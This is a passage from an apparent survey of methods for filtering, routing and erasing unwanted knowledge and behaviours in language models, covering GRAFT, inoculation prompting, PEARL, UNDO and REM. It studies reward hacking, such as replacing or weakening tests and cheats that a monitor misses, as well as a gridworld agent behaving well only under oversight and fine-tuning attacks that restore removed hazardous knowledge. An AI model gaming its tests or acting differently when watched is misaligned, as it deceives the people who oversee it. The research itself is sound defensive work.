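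Seeing the replies as text might have helped the models, so Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games in which no check occurred. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the played move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. Removing every example of check from the training data therefore barely affected how well the models chose a reply to one.

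They also worked out how much of the skill returns when a filter misses some of the examples. Let *f* be the fraction of examples that remain, and *o* the odds of a legal reply, meaning the probability of a legal reply divided by the probability of an illegal one. At equal loss on the rest of the data, the odds at a given position are

$$o_f = f\,o_1 + (1-f)\,o_0$$

where *o*₁ belongs to a model trained on all the examples and *o*₀ to one trained on none. Suppose those odds are 20 to 1 and 1 to 1. A model that trains on a tenth of the examples has odds of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1, or 2.9 to 1. Its probability of a legal reply is 74%, compared with 50% for no examples and 95% for all of them. A filter that misses a tenth of the examples thus leaves more than half of the improvement in place.

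The formula closely predicted the results for responses to check in chess, and did reasonably well for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on web text. For skills in other domains, including Othello and written descriptions of molecules, the predictions needed parameters fitted to the data. As the chess models improved, those trained on fewer examples fell further behind fully trained ones, which agrees with Roland and colleagues' finding that the gap widens with scale.

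### How cheaply a filtered model can learn the missing skill

The same general progress makes a missing skill easier to acquire. When Marosi and Antal restored the loss on replies to check, the most advanced chess models reached a set level of competence with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed. The figure is 3.1% to 7.5% including a short preparatory phase that restored the optimiser's state and contained none of the missing examples.

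A more advanced model might learn any new rule faster. To test this, the researchers made a control rule by shuffling the labels of the moves that answer a check. A model starting from random parameters learned the shuffled rule about as quickly as the real one. The same advanced chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the shuffled rule as the real one. Much of the saving was therefore specific to the withheld skill, parts of which the models had already learned from other positions.

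The amount of training needed to regain a removed ability kept falling as the models improved. Once a normally trained model at the same stage would have reached the required level, each further 2.7-fold increase in its odds of success cut the training needed about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold for molecules. A 7-billion-parameter model also relearned the programming language Rust with little training after Marosi and Antal filtered most of it from the training text.

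This may be compatible with Roland and colleagues' finding that larger models recovered less of the removed virology when fine-tuned, because the two results use different measures. If Roland and colleagues used the same half a million tokens at every size, the attack became much weaker relative to the training as models grew. At the usual ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, half a million tokens is 5% of the specialist text for a 50-million-parameter model and 0.05% for a 5-billion-parameter one. A fixed amount of fine-tuning could then recover a smaller share of the gap for larger models, even though they needed a smaller share of the data for full recovery.

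Whether filtering withstands fine-tuning also depends on how much fine-tuning the attacker does. The table adds a study by Rathi and Radford (2026), who filtered medicine out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Marosi and Antal summarise its results. The second column gives the fine-tuning tokens on the removed subject as a share of all pretraining tokens.

| Experiment | Fine-tuning as a share of pretraining | Result for filtered models |
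|---|---|---|
| Roland and colleagues, 800 million parameters | 0.003% | Stayed well below the baseline |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion | 0.05% | Withstood the attack |
| Rathi and Radford, up to 1.8 billion | Under 0.2% | Reached the baseline |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million | 2.3% to 2.5% | Reached the baseline |

The subjects and measures differ too much for the table to give a threshold, but the experiments in which filtering held up also had the smallest attacks. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, 0.2% of pretraining would be 1.1 billion tokens, nearly four times as much as they tried. Filtering may still protect these models, since an attacker would have to collect that much specialist text, but it doesn't make them permanently incapable of learning the subject.

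If a model relearns a skill faster than a randomly initialised model learns it, that is weak evidence that the skill was only suppressed, because the chess models learned the skill very quickly without ever having trained on it. A relearning test has to compare the model with a filtered model that is equally good at everything else. Shilov and colleagues' undertrained checkpoints come close to that standard.

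## Removing behaviours learned in post-training

A model learns reward hacking in post-training, the stage after pretraining, from its own attempts at a task, so a developer has no body of text to filter out beforehand. The developer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a monitor flags cheating, but real monitors miss some cheats. Those cheats still earn full reward while the others are penalised, so training steers the model towards them. Gradient routing instead uses the monitor's flags to determine which parameters learn from an attempt, and leaves the reward unchanged.

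### The gridworld

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that moves around a grid of 25 squares. One square holds a diamond and another a ghost, and an episode ends when the network reaches either or after 32 moves. The developer wants the network to go to the diamond, but the reward depends on what a square holds only if that square is under oversight. At the start of an episode, a random draw decides whether each of the two squares is under oversight. The network receives the result as part of its input, so it can learn to behave well only under oversight.

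A natural reward is −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other target. The network trained with this reward avoided ghosts under oversight but went to any other ghost that was closer than the diamond.

For the routed version, the researchers gave +1 for reaching either target. The network had two modules, called experts, and a gate that mixed their outputs:

$$\text{output} = g\,E_{\text{diamond}} + (1-g)\,E_{\text{ghost}}$$

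When the network reached a diamond or a ghost under oversight, only the expert for that object learned from the episode, and the gate learned to favour that expert. Episodes that ended at a square without oversight updated the whole network. After training, the researchers fixed *g* at 1, which removed the ghost expert.

The routed network did about as well with 5% oversight as the alternatives did with 30%. Training only on episodes with a known outcome failed whenever oversight was below 40%, no matter how long it ran. Cloud and colleagues also tested an idealised filter that had access to every outcome but trained on only a random share of the episodes. At 10% oversight, it needed three to four times as much training as routing to reach the same performance, though it eventually did better. The routed network rarely headed for a ghost, but it would walk into one on its shortest path to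 the diamond, because removing the ghost expert had removed the attraction to ghosts without teaching the network to avoid them.

### How GRAFT works

Ward and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in a method they call Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT). They freeze a pretrained model and add a retain adapter and a forget adapter, each made of extra neurons in every MLP layer. In their 8-billion-parameter model, each adapter has 64 neurons per layer, and together they add about 0.7% to the parameter count. The new neurons' output weights start at zero, so the adapters have no effect until training changes those weights.

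The model then trains on the target task with both adapters on, and in an anchor environment, a similar task that offers no opportunity to cheat, with the forget adapter off. Attempts at the two tasks update different parameters.

| Attempt | Adapters switched on | Update to retain adapter | Update to forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target task, flagged | Both | None | Double strength |
| Target task, not flagged | Both | Normal | Normal |
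| Anchor task | Retain only | Normal | None |

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. Anchor training optimises the model in the form that will be deployed, as SGTM does when it switches off the forget parameters on retain text.

GRAFT makes two adjustments to stop the monitor from influencing the reward indirectly. First, it doubles the update from flagged attempts, because they update only one adapter while unflagged attempts update two. Without doubling, training would reinforce flagged cheats about half as strongly as the ones the monitor misses, which would recreate the problem with penalties in a milder form. Second, it changes how the Adam optimiser estimates the size of each parameter's gradient. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of this size, which would cancel much of the effect of masking and doubling, so GRAFT computes the estimate from the gradients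 as they would be without routing.

The last adjustment concerns the reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Under GRPO the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Suppose a group of four contains two flagged cheats and one honest solution, each with a reward of 1, and one honest failure with a reward of 0. The average is 0.75, so the honest solution is 0.25 above it and the failure 0.75 below. The retain adapter learns only from these two attempts and would receive mostly discouragement. GRAFT therefore averages over the unflagged attempts only:

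$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{mean reward of unflagged attempts}}{\text{standard deviation of all rewards in the group}}$$

The mean is now 0.5, and the honest solution and the failure count equally in opposite directions. The rewards themselves don't change.

Ward and colleagues also tried low-rank adapters, which separated the two kinds of behaviour less well. They suggest this is because two adapters both add a correction to the same weight matrix. If each correction could take any value, every unflagged attempt would change both corrections identically. Extra neurons have their own input weights and activations, so two sets can respond differently to the same attempt.

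### Supplying the bad behaviour during training

GRAFT is related to several methods that deliberately induce a bad behaviour during training and then remove the cause. If something temporary already makes the model misbehave, the permanent parameters have less to learn from examples of misbehaviour.

In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and the developer removes that instruction before deployment. In a toy test in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained a model to give playful, brief answers, using prompts that asked for brevity. When the request was removed, the model was almost as playful as one trained normally but showed almost none of the brevity.

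However, the behaviour may still be there. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The models behaved well by default, but telling them that they were evil easily brought the bad behaviour back. Even an instruction to write secure code brought it back to some degree, so in the terms used here the behaviour was suppressed.

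Preventative steering replaces the instruction with a vector, which the developer adds to the model's activations during training and removes afterwards. Ward and colleagues computed their vector by subtracting the average activation in honest attempts from the average in cheating attempts.

Inoculation adapters use trained parameters in place of an inoculation prompt. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train an adapter on examples of the bad behaviour alone. They freeze it, train a second adapter on the real task with the first one attached, and then discard the first. Unlike a prompt, an adapter can supply a behaviour that the model refuses to produce or can't produce on request. In one test, the training answers were French text in a cipher the model didn't know. Models trained with an inoculation adapter learned to answer in French without reliably learning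 the cipher, whereas inoculation prompting didn't stop models from learning it.

Across nine set-ups, the basic version of the adapter strongly suppressed bad behaviour but kept less of the desired behaviour than prompting or steering did. The averages have wide margins of error. The basic version left far fewer prompts that could bring the bad behaviour back than inoculation prompting did. Variants that kept more of the desired behaviour left more such prompts than the basic version.

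GRAFT's forget adapter also supplies the bad behaviour, but it learns the behaviour from flagged attempts in the same run. The developer doesn't need a separate set of examples or a prompt that elicits cheating.

### Cheating on the arithmetic puzzle

Ward and colleagues' main experiment used the arithmetic puzzle described earlier, in which the model returns both its solution and the code that tests it. The model was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It could cheat in three broad ways, by replacing the test, weakening it, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every case in which the model replaced the test and none of the other two kinds. Before the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model to cheat occasionally, which made the later runs more consistent. This fine-tuned version, called the base model below, cheated in 4.7% of its attempts.

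Reinforcement learning without a safeguard produced a model that cheated most of the time. With a reward penalty, the model stopped using the cheat that the monitor could detect and used an undetected one in about 26% of its attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who could see only the reward and the monitor's flags would have thought this model did not cheat. The alternative to GRAFT that did best on those two measures was a penalty-trained model that cheated 28% of the time.

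GRAFT's model cheated in up to 38% of its attempts while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter lowered the rate to 1.6%, averaged over eight training runs. On a version of the puzzle that made cheating impossible, the model solved 79.2% of the problems, compared with 60.2% for the base model. This is a gain of 19 points, although Ward and colleagues also describe it as roughly 16. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and models trained with them solved fewer problems.

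In one control experiment, the researchers trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one. The model solved as many problems as with routing but cheated in about 22% of its attempts, so the routing was necessary. In a second control, training only in the anchor environment, a set of LeetCode programming problems, taught the model no cheating but improved it only slightly at the puzzle. Leaving out anchor training made no significant difference here, with a cheating rate of 0.4% and a solve rate of 77.8%.

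The cheats that the monitor couldn't detect never became common in the GRAFT runs. Ward and colleagues attribute this to the unchanged reward. Once the model had learned a cheat that earned full marks, other cheats couldn't increase its reward, so training didn't favour them. They call this preempting exploration. A penalty removes this protection because the detected cheat no longer earns full marks. The effect depends on the model generating its own attempts, so it can't occur in ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples, where GRAFT has to rely on the inoculation effect or on absorption.

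GRAFT's advantage over inoculation prompting also depends on the task. In another version of the puzzle, cheating could earn a reward on only half of the prompts, and the other half stated that changes to the test would be ignored. The model could keep learning honest solutions on those prompts even if it always cheated on the rest. In this version, all the methods solved about the same share of problems, and inoculation prompting also matched GRAFT on cheating.

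### Six toy tasks and the conditions for failure

Ward and colleagues tested a wider range of conditions with SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, on six simple tasks, including adding numbers, sorting a list and answering questions about cities. In most tasks, the model could earn extra reward by inserting emphatic or flattering words, and the monitor recognised only some of those words.

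When models were trained with a reward penalty or with the flagged attempts filtered out, almost all of their cheating went undetected. GRAFT produced less cheating than any other method and still improved on the base model's performance at the tasks. Preempting exploration can't fully explain this result, because in some tasks the model kept producing undetected cheats throughout training.

These runs did partly use the monitor in the reward. The researchers had trouble designing separate anchor tasks for such a weak model, so in a fifth of the attempts in each batch they used the target task with the forget adapter off and penalised flagged cheating. Without these attempts, performance fell to nearly zero on two of the tasks and below the base model's on a third. Anchor training matters a lot in some settings, although it made no significant difference in the arithmetic puzzle.

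The researchers also reduced the share of detectable cheats that the monitor flagged, from all to a half, a quarter and a tenth. GRAFT's models cheated less than the penalised models at every level, but they were often worse at the task. One reason may be that some of the honest skill ends up in the forget adapter and is removed with it.

GRAFT can fail outright when the model cheats on every prompt, as it did in a harder version of the sorting task. The model produced no honest solutions for training to reinforce, so it never learned to sort. A reward penalty worked slightly better there because it made honest sorting worthwhile on at least some prompts. GRAFT can also fail when the flagged cheats don't resemble the missed ones closely enough. In the addition task, the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time when the researchers swapped the words that the monitor could and couldn't detect.

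Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail and didn't measure how common such tasks are in practice. Their monitors were also simple rules, whereas a company would probably use another language model. A developer with several monitors could combine the two methods, using some monitors for routing and others for penalties.

### Fine-tuning a larger model on transcripts with cheating

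In the largest test, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, without reinforcement learning, on transcripts of stronger models doing programming tasks over many steps. Half of the transcripts contained cheating. They labelled a random 20% of those to simulate a monitor that never flagged honest work but missed 80% of the cheating. The labelled transcripts updated only the forget adapter. About 44% of the remaining transcripts also contained cheating. A random 1% of the remaining transcripts served as anchor examples, and the others updated both adapters.

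They tested each method on 99 new tasks with flaws in their grading. In one condition the model received only the task, and in the other it was also told to look for a way to pass the grading without doing the work. The table gives approximate rates of cheating.

| Model | Task only | Told to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-32B | Under 5% | 30% |
| Trained on perfectly filtered data | Under 5% | 30% |
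| Both adapters trained on everything, one deleted | Under 5% | 80% |
| GRAFT | Under 5% | 0% |

Without the instructions, the methods gave similar results. Even the version without routing rarely cheated, and it solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. With the instructions, the models differed much more, and GRAFT solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would therefore have missed most of the effect of training.

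The other baselines included two inoculation prompts, an inoculation adapter and gradient ascent. For gradient ascent, the researchers reversed the gradients on labelled transcripts while the model learned from everything else. They tried multiplying the reversed gradients by up to four and reported the best result. Models trained with any of these methods also cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks when the prompt contained only the task. Removing the labelled transcripts didn't achieve this, because most of the cheating stayed in the data. GRAFT did better overall than the inoculation adapter, which suggests that it helps to keep training the forget adapter during the main training.

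Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method. The model that cheated on none of 99 tasks could still have a true cheating rate of up to about 3%, and another training run might give a different rate. Random labelling also makes the test easier than it would be if the labels came from a monitor with systematic blind spots.

### What deleting the adapter removed

After the forget adapter is deleted, the model consists of its frozen original weights and the retain adapter. Deletion can remove only what post-training put into the forget adapter, so the original weights still contain any ability to cheat that the model had before post-training.

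Ward and colleagues' tests on two other sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, are consistent with this. The researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter model problems from both sets in a format similar to the arithmetic puzzle's, with opportunities to cheat. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Base model | Both adapters | Forget adapter deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, cheating | 1.4 | 8.7 | 1.2 |
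| HumanEval, task performance | 60.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| LeetCode, cheating | 11.5 | 39.6 | 9.9 |
| LeetCode, task performance | 28.7 | 27.2 | 31.3 |

On LeetCode, the model with both adapters mostly cheated in a way that the arithmetic puzzle had never allowed, so the forget adapter had learned something more general than one trick. Deleting that adapter returned cheating to roughly the base model's level. However, in four of five versions whose prompts differed more from the training format, the forget adapter barely increased cheating, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

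When the rate falls well below the base model's, the retain adapter must be responsible, because it is the only remaining difference between the two models. This happened on the arithmetic puzzle, where cheating fell from 4.7% to 1.6%. The effect was much clearer in the 32-billion-parameter model, which never cheated when told to, while the base model did so in roughly 30% of tasks. The retain adapter had changed the model's tendency to cheat but left the capability in place. Anyone with access to the weights could delete that adapter as well and recover the original model.

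One possible explanation is that the retain adapter learns to offset the forget adapter's cheating. Doubled updates on the labelled cheating make the combined model cheat more often than the 44% rate that would fit the unlabelled transcripts. Training on those transcripts then shifts both adapters away from cheating. The next labelled examples move the forget adapter back towards cheating but never update the retain adapter, which may therefore keep moving away from it. When the forget adapter is removed, the retain adapter's shift away from cheating remains. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how GRAFT could produce less cheating than perfectly filtered data, which provide honest examples but no excess cheating for training to correct.

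A lower rate isn't always better. The test instructions told the model that it was an authorised tester looking for weaknesses in the grading. GRAFT's model ignored them and attempted an honest solution every time. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might not want this, since the model wasn't following its user's instructions. A company that wanted to check its own grading code would find this model less useful.

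Cloud and colleagues anticipated that removing a tendency, which they call a disposition, would differ from removing a capability. A harmful capability is hard to isolate because it overlaps with useful ones, as hacking does with security research. But if a developer removes it, the rest of the model can safely be trained further. They expect a disposition to be easier to isolate but harder to manage afterwards. The remaining parts of the model may have to handle situations that the deleted part used to handle, and the further training that would normally fix this could change the disposition again. Anchor training addresses the first problem by training the remaining parts to handle those situations before the deletion. A relearning test would show how serious the second problem is, but Ward and colleagues don't report one for GRAFT.

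### Erasing a behaviour afterwards

Developers often discover a bad behaviour only after training, when it is too late to route it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) discussed erasure as a possible way to remove reward hacking. Researchers have since mostly tried to replace the behaviour by training the model to do something else.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a test of erasure. The researchers taught two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They measured how often a model switched from the correct answer to the planted one when the hint was added. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this rate was 26.1% before it learned to cheat and 70.3% afterwards.

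They then tried to remove the cheating with gradient ascent on the cheating examples, fine-tuning on correct answers, and GRPO with a reward for the correct answer. They also introduced a variant of GRPO called PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). PEARL stores examples of the model cheating, cuts them off partway through, has the model continue from there, and rewards it for returning to the correct answer. This practice is meant to make the model harder to push back into cheating.

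Gradient ascent worked badly on both models. GPT-OSS-20B still switched to the planted answer 44.7% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-4B stopped switching but answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly, so ascent had also damaged the model. Fine-tuning on correct answers and PEARL worked much better on both models. GRPO also worked much better on GPT-OSS-20B, but on Qwen3-4B it left the switching rate at 74.8% and lowered accuracy on questions without a hint from 46.8% to 25.1%. The researchers then tested whether the effects lasted. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B switched, in per cent.

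| Method | After removal | After training on 6,000 unrelated examples | After training on 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 5.9 | 11.1 | 35.5 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 4.1 | 21.8 |

The unrelated examples were reasoning problems. Training on them roughly doubled the switching rate for every method, so each method had suppressed some of the cheating without removing it. But the rates stayed well below the original model's 26.1%. As with GRAFT, the training had created a tendency that the original model lacked.

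This new tendency may also have slowed relearning. The researchers had originally taught the cheat with 2,000 examples, four-fifths of which contained a hint, and that raised the rate to 70.3%. After a similar number of cheating examples, the repaired models reached only 22% to 36%. If the training settings were comparable, the repaired models learned the cheat more slowly than a model that had never learned it, which would be a strange result in a relearning test for knowledge. On Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning on correct answers held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples.

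PEARL's advantage was clearer for a broader problem called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in general. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until it gave harmful answers to 29.5% of open-ended questions. Fine-tuning on general safety data lowered this to 3.8%, GRPO to 3.2% and PEARL to 1.0%. After the researchers trained the models on up to 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the rates were 14.8%, 6.3% and under 2% respectively.

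Training on corrected answers is a simpler repair that can also have a large immediate effect. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had become misaligned from training on bad medical advice. After 107 updates on corrected answers, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. The same number of updates on ordinary chat data lowered it only to 14.9%. Correct answers to different medical questions worked as well as corrections of the original ones. Epifano didn't test whether the repair would survive further training. He also cites work showing that harmless fine-tuning can hide this kind of misalignment on standard questions, while prompts that resemble the original training data can still bring it out.

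To study reward hacking, Epifano fine-tuned a model on a mixture of ordinary examples and 605 examples of cheating, which raised its cheating score from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100. Removing a quarter of the cheating examples and training again did not change the score, but replacing those examples with honest answers to the same prompts lowered it by 21 points. With so many cheating examples still in the data, adding honest examples of the same tasks apparently reduced cheating much more than just removing some of the bad ones. This is a problem for data filtering whenever a monitor finds only part of the cheating.

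*IR³* (2026) instead proposes estimating which parts of a trained model's implicit reward come from cheating, then fine-tuning the model with those parts removed or penalised. Any such change could cause misalignment elsewhere. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), unlearning a model's refusals on one narrow subject reduced those refusals as intended but also made the model misaligned in other areas. Adding retain data from the affected areas largely reversed this misalignment.

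These results are not directly comparable with GRAFT's because they come from different models and different kinds of bad behaviour, and Ward and colleagues' own baselines all intervene before or during training. A fair test would train a model on the arithmetic puzzle without any safeguard, erase the cheating afterwards and compare the result with GRAFT. Erasure would start at a disadvantage because training collapsed in two of the three runs without a safeguard, and on average the models ended up far worse than the base model at solving the puzzle honestly. Even if erasure removed all the cheating, the model would still have to learn the task.

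## Strengthening erasure with distillation or added parameters

Plain erasure is easy to undo because most of the knowledge stays in the model's original parameters. Routing or filtering would mean retraining an existing model. The developer can instead copy the erased model's behaviour into fresh parameters, or train the model to resist fine-tuning that would restore the knowledge. Another option is to move the unwanted learning into new neurons and delete them, though this has so far been shown to work only in image models.

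### Distilling the erased model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. Developers already use it to make small, cheap versions of large models. Lee and colleagues take an erased model as the teacher and give the student the same architecture but random parameters. At each position in a text, the student minimises the KL divergence from the teacher's prediction:

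$$L = \sum_x P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(x)}{P_{\text{student}}(x)}$$

where *x* runs over the vocabulary. To see why this could leave suppressed knowledge behind, recall the neuron that makes "Basil" more likely and the later neuron that cancels it. The teacher's predictions are the same as if neither neuron existed. The student has only those predictions to learn from, so it has no reason to build either neuron.

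Lee and colleagues tested this on their bilingual model and on a 300-million-parameter model that was meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. They erased with gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU. On the bilingual model, 100 updates of MaxEnt raised the Korean loss from 3.47 to 12.38 and the English loss only from 4.94 to 4.99. They then distilled each erased model on its original pretraining mixture, with as many updates as the original training run. To test each model, they fine-tuned it on the forget set for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates and reported the rate that restored the most of the erased ability.

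The students relearned far more slowly than their teachers, and some relearned about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher.

A student therefore copies its teacher's mistakes. Distillation doesn't require labeled text, but if the erasure failed to suppress the teacher's predictions on some kind of virology text, the student will learn virology from that text. Distillation makes an erasure harder to reverse, but it doesn't make the erasure cover more of the subject.

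### UNDO: damaging the model before distilling

Training a student from random parameters costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues' cheaper variant, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), starts from a damaged copy of the erased model instead. The developer first erases the knowledge as usual, which produces the teacher. The second step makes the student by shrinking the teacher's parameters and adding noise:

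$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

*N* is a set of random values like those that start an ordinary training run, α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β scales the noise. For example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a parameter of 0.80 with a noise value of 0.05 becomes 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.06 × 0.05, or 0.323. In the third step, the student learns from the teacher's predictions until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

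At α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and at α = β = 1 it is completely random. The choice of α mattered much more than the choice of β, and shrinking the parameters without adding noise also worked.

Sondej and Yang found that erasures which disrupted general performance were the easiest to reverse. In their experiments, the attacker's retraining repaired the damage and restored the erased facts too. UNDO damages the whole model but repairs it before release, using predictions from a teacher that no longer shows those facts. This difference probably explains why the damage doesn't make UNDO's erasure easy to reverse.

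To measure the benefit, Lee and colleagues placed each model's performance on the forget set after relearning on a scale between the plain erased model and the filtered one:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{erased}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{erased}}}$$

A value of 0 means UNDO added nothing, and 1 means it matched filtering. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the compute used, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain.

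### Is UNDO cheaper than retraining on filtered data?

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of filtering while using 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify every document.

The saving in compute is less certain. Lee and colleagues counted training steps, but each distillation step also has to run the teacher. A training step usually takes about three times as much compute as a prediction alone, so running the teacher adds roughly a third. On that estimate, distillation takes between 80% and 107% of the compute needed for retraining. The student could also stop training at 95% of its teacher's retain performance, whereas the filtered model completed its training. UNDO saves more compute at intermediate settings but is less robust. With α = 0.6, the student needed about 35% of the pretraining text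 for the language task and 20% for arithmetic.

UNDO still resisted relearning better than several other methods. RepNoise and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) both deteriorated badly under the longer relearning attacks. SAM looks for parameters around which small changes barely affect the loss, in the hope that fine-tuning will have less effect. Xiao and colleagues also found SAM unreliable, because it only sometimes reduced relearning, and then slightly and often while lowering general performance. Their own addition, MCU, gave more consistent gains and requires no distillation.

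The results were less impressive on hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, an existing model from Google. Lee and colleagues first had to rebuild the training sets, because most erasure methods reached a low loss with the original forget and retain texts but didn't generalise to the WMDP questions. Perhaps this was because the two sets differed in more than subject, so the researchers had another language model write questions and answers from both sets in the same format.

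They then distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the text Gemma had trained on. This took about seven hours on one GPU and repaired only light damage. MMLU accuracy was 0.55 in the original model, 0.49 after UNDO with α = 0.25, and 0.37 with α = 0.35. With α = 0.6, it stayed at 0.25, which is chance. UNDO made MaxEnt and RMU harder to reverse in every WMDP test, but other methods did about as well once the loss of general performance is counted.

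Lee and colleagues attribute the shortfall to undertraining. If Gemma needed the same share of its pretraining text as the small models did at α = 0.6, distillation would take 400 to 700 billion tokens. A company that already plans to distil its model can erase first at little extra cost. Anyone else needs the model's weights, a small labelled set, a large supply of general text and a sizeable fraction of a pretraining budget.

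### Redirecting unwanted learning into new neurons

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, address a different weakness of erasure, that the developer may have found only some of the bad data. They tested REM only on image classifiers, using a small convolutional network that sorts photographs and a vision transformer that reads house numbers. They corrupted 1,000 training images by giving them random wrong labels, swapping the labels of two classes, or adding a pattern, called a trigger, and a label chosen by an imagined attacker. They then identified between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images for the erasure method.

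When some corrupted images remain unidentified, the retain set contains them. Erasure usually damages a model's general performance, but repairing it on such a retain set also brings the corruption back. The trigger returns especially easily, because a few examples are enough to teach the pattern. REM tries to control where the model relearns it:

1. Add randomly initialised neurons to the trained network.
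2. Erase the known corrupted images from the original neurons with NPO, using no retain data. This damages general performance.
3. Repair the enlarged network on the whole training set. Each image passes through all the original neurons and a random subset of the new ones, but the known corrupted images all share one subset. NPO continues to act on the original neurons.
4. Delete the new neurons.

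Steps 2 and 3 repeat for several passes through the data. The shared subset is trained on every known corrupted image, so it becomes the easiest place to store what those images have in common. Unlike gradient routing, REM controls which new neurons take part in a prediction, and it uses NPO instead of a gradient mask to keep the corruption out of the original neurons.

Each score in the table is a method's accuracy on clean test images multiplied by its accuracy in assigning corrupted images to their correct classes. Scores are averaged over all types of corruption and all shares of known images, on a scale from 0 to 100.

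| Method | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 31.7 | 51.0 |
| Retraining without the known corrupted images | 48.5 | 56.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.5 | 67.1 |
| NPO | 56.4 | 65.6 |
| REM | 73.4 | 73.3 |

REM beat retraining from scratch because the unidentified images also corrupted the retrained model. Redirection accounts for only part of REM's lead over NPO. When Schoepf and colleagues replaced redirection with ordinary repair on the retain set and kept the continued NPO, the convolutional network still scored 69.8.

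REM needs the model's weights and several more passes through the original training data, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model. Its scores measure how well the model behaves after deletion, but not how quickly fine-tuning would bring the corruption back.

### Why routing is hard to add to a finished language model

ERA's inventors tried several ways of adding neurons to a trained language model and routing the forget set to them, but none worked. One of them suspected that it is too late to do this once a model has settled on how it represents concepts, but acknowledged that they might just have lacked imagination.

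Schoepf and colleagues' account of REM suggests a more specific reason. A trained network already has neurons that help predict the forget set, so further training reuses them instead of moving their contents elsewhere. Because the network already predicts the forget set well, there is also little error for new neurons to correct. Routing a new behaviour into an adapter, as GRAFT does with reward hacking, avoids this problem because the model has not yet learned most of the behaviour.

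REM avoids it by erasing first, which creates errors for the new neurons to correct. Whether that would work in a language model is an open question. If the erasure only suppresses the knowledge, the original neurons might recover it before the new ones learn it.

### Preparing a model for later erasure

A developer who has not yet trained the model can make later erasure more effective, for example by combining ERA with RMU. Cloud and colleagues found the combination harder to reverse than either method alone. They applied RMU after completing all the steps of ERA, including the deletion and repair. ERA may have left less knowledge for retraining to recover, while RMU suppressed some of what remained.

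This addresses how easily RMU can be reversed, but it requires labels and routing from the start of pretraining. The evidence is also limited to one small model, one subject and a short relearning test.

*Learn to be Unlearned* addresses the damage that erasure does to other knowledge, and doesn't require the developer to know in advance what to erase. Its method, clustered gradient routing, is the one mentioned earlier that confines erasure to a single block of parameters. It groups the training texts by meaning, without labels, and trains a small router that determines which block receives the main update from each group. Every block still contributes to every prediction, and the developer freezes the router before erasing anything.

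The method preserves general performance better than existing methods, but the degree of forgetting and the risk that an outsider could detect the removed data are about the same. This is expected, because the final step is still plain erasure. The developer changes the block instead of deleting it because the block also holds everything else the model learned from that group of texts. The paper appeared at a workshop of the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference.

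### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

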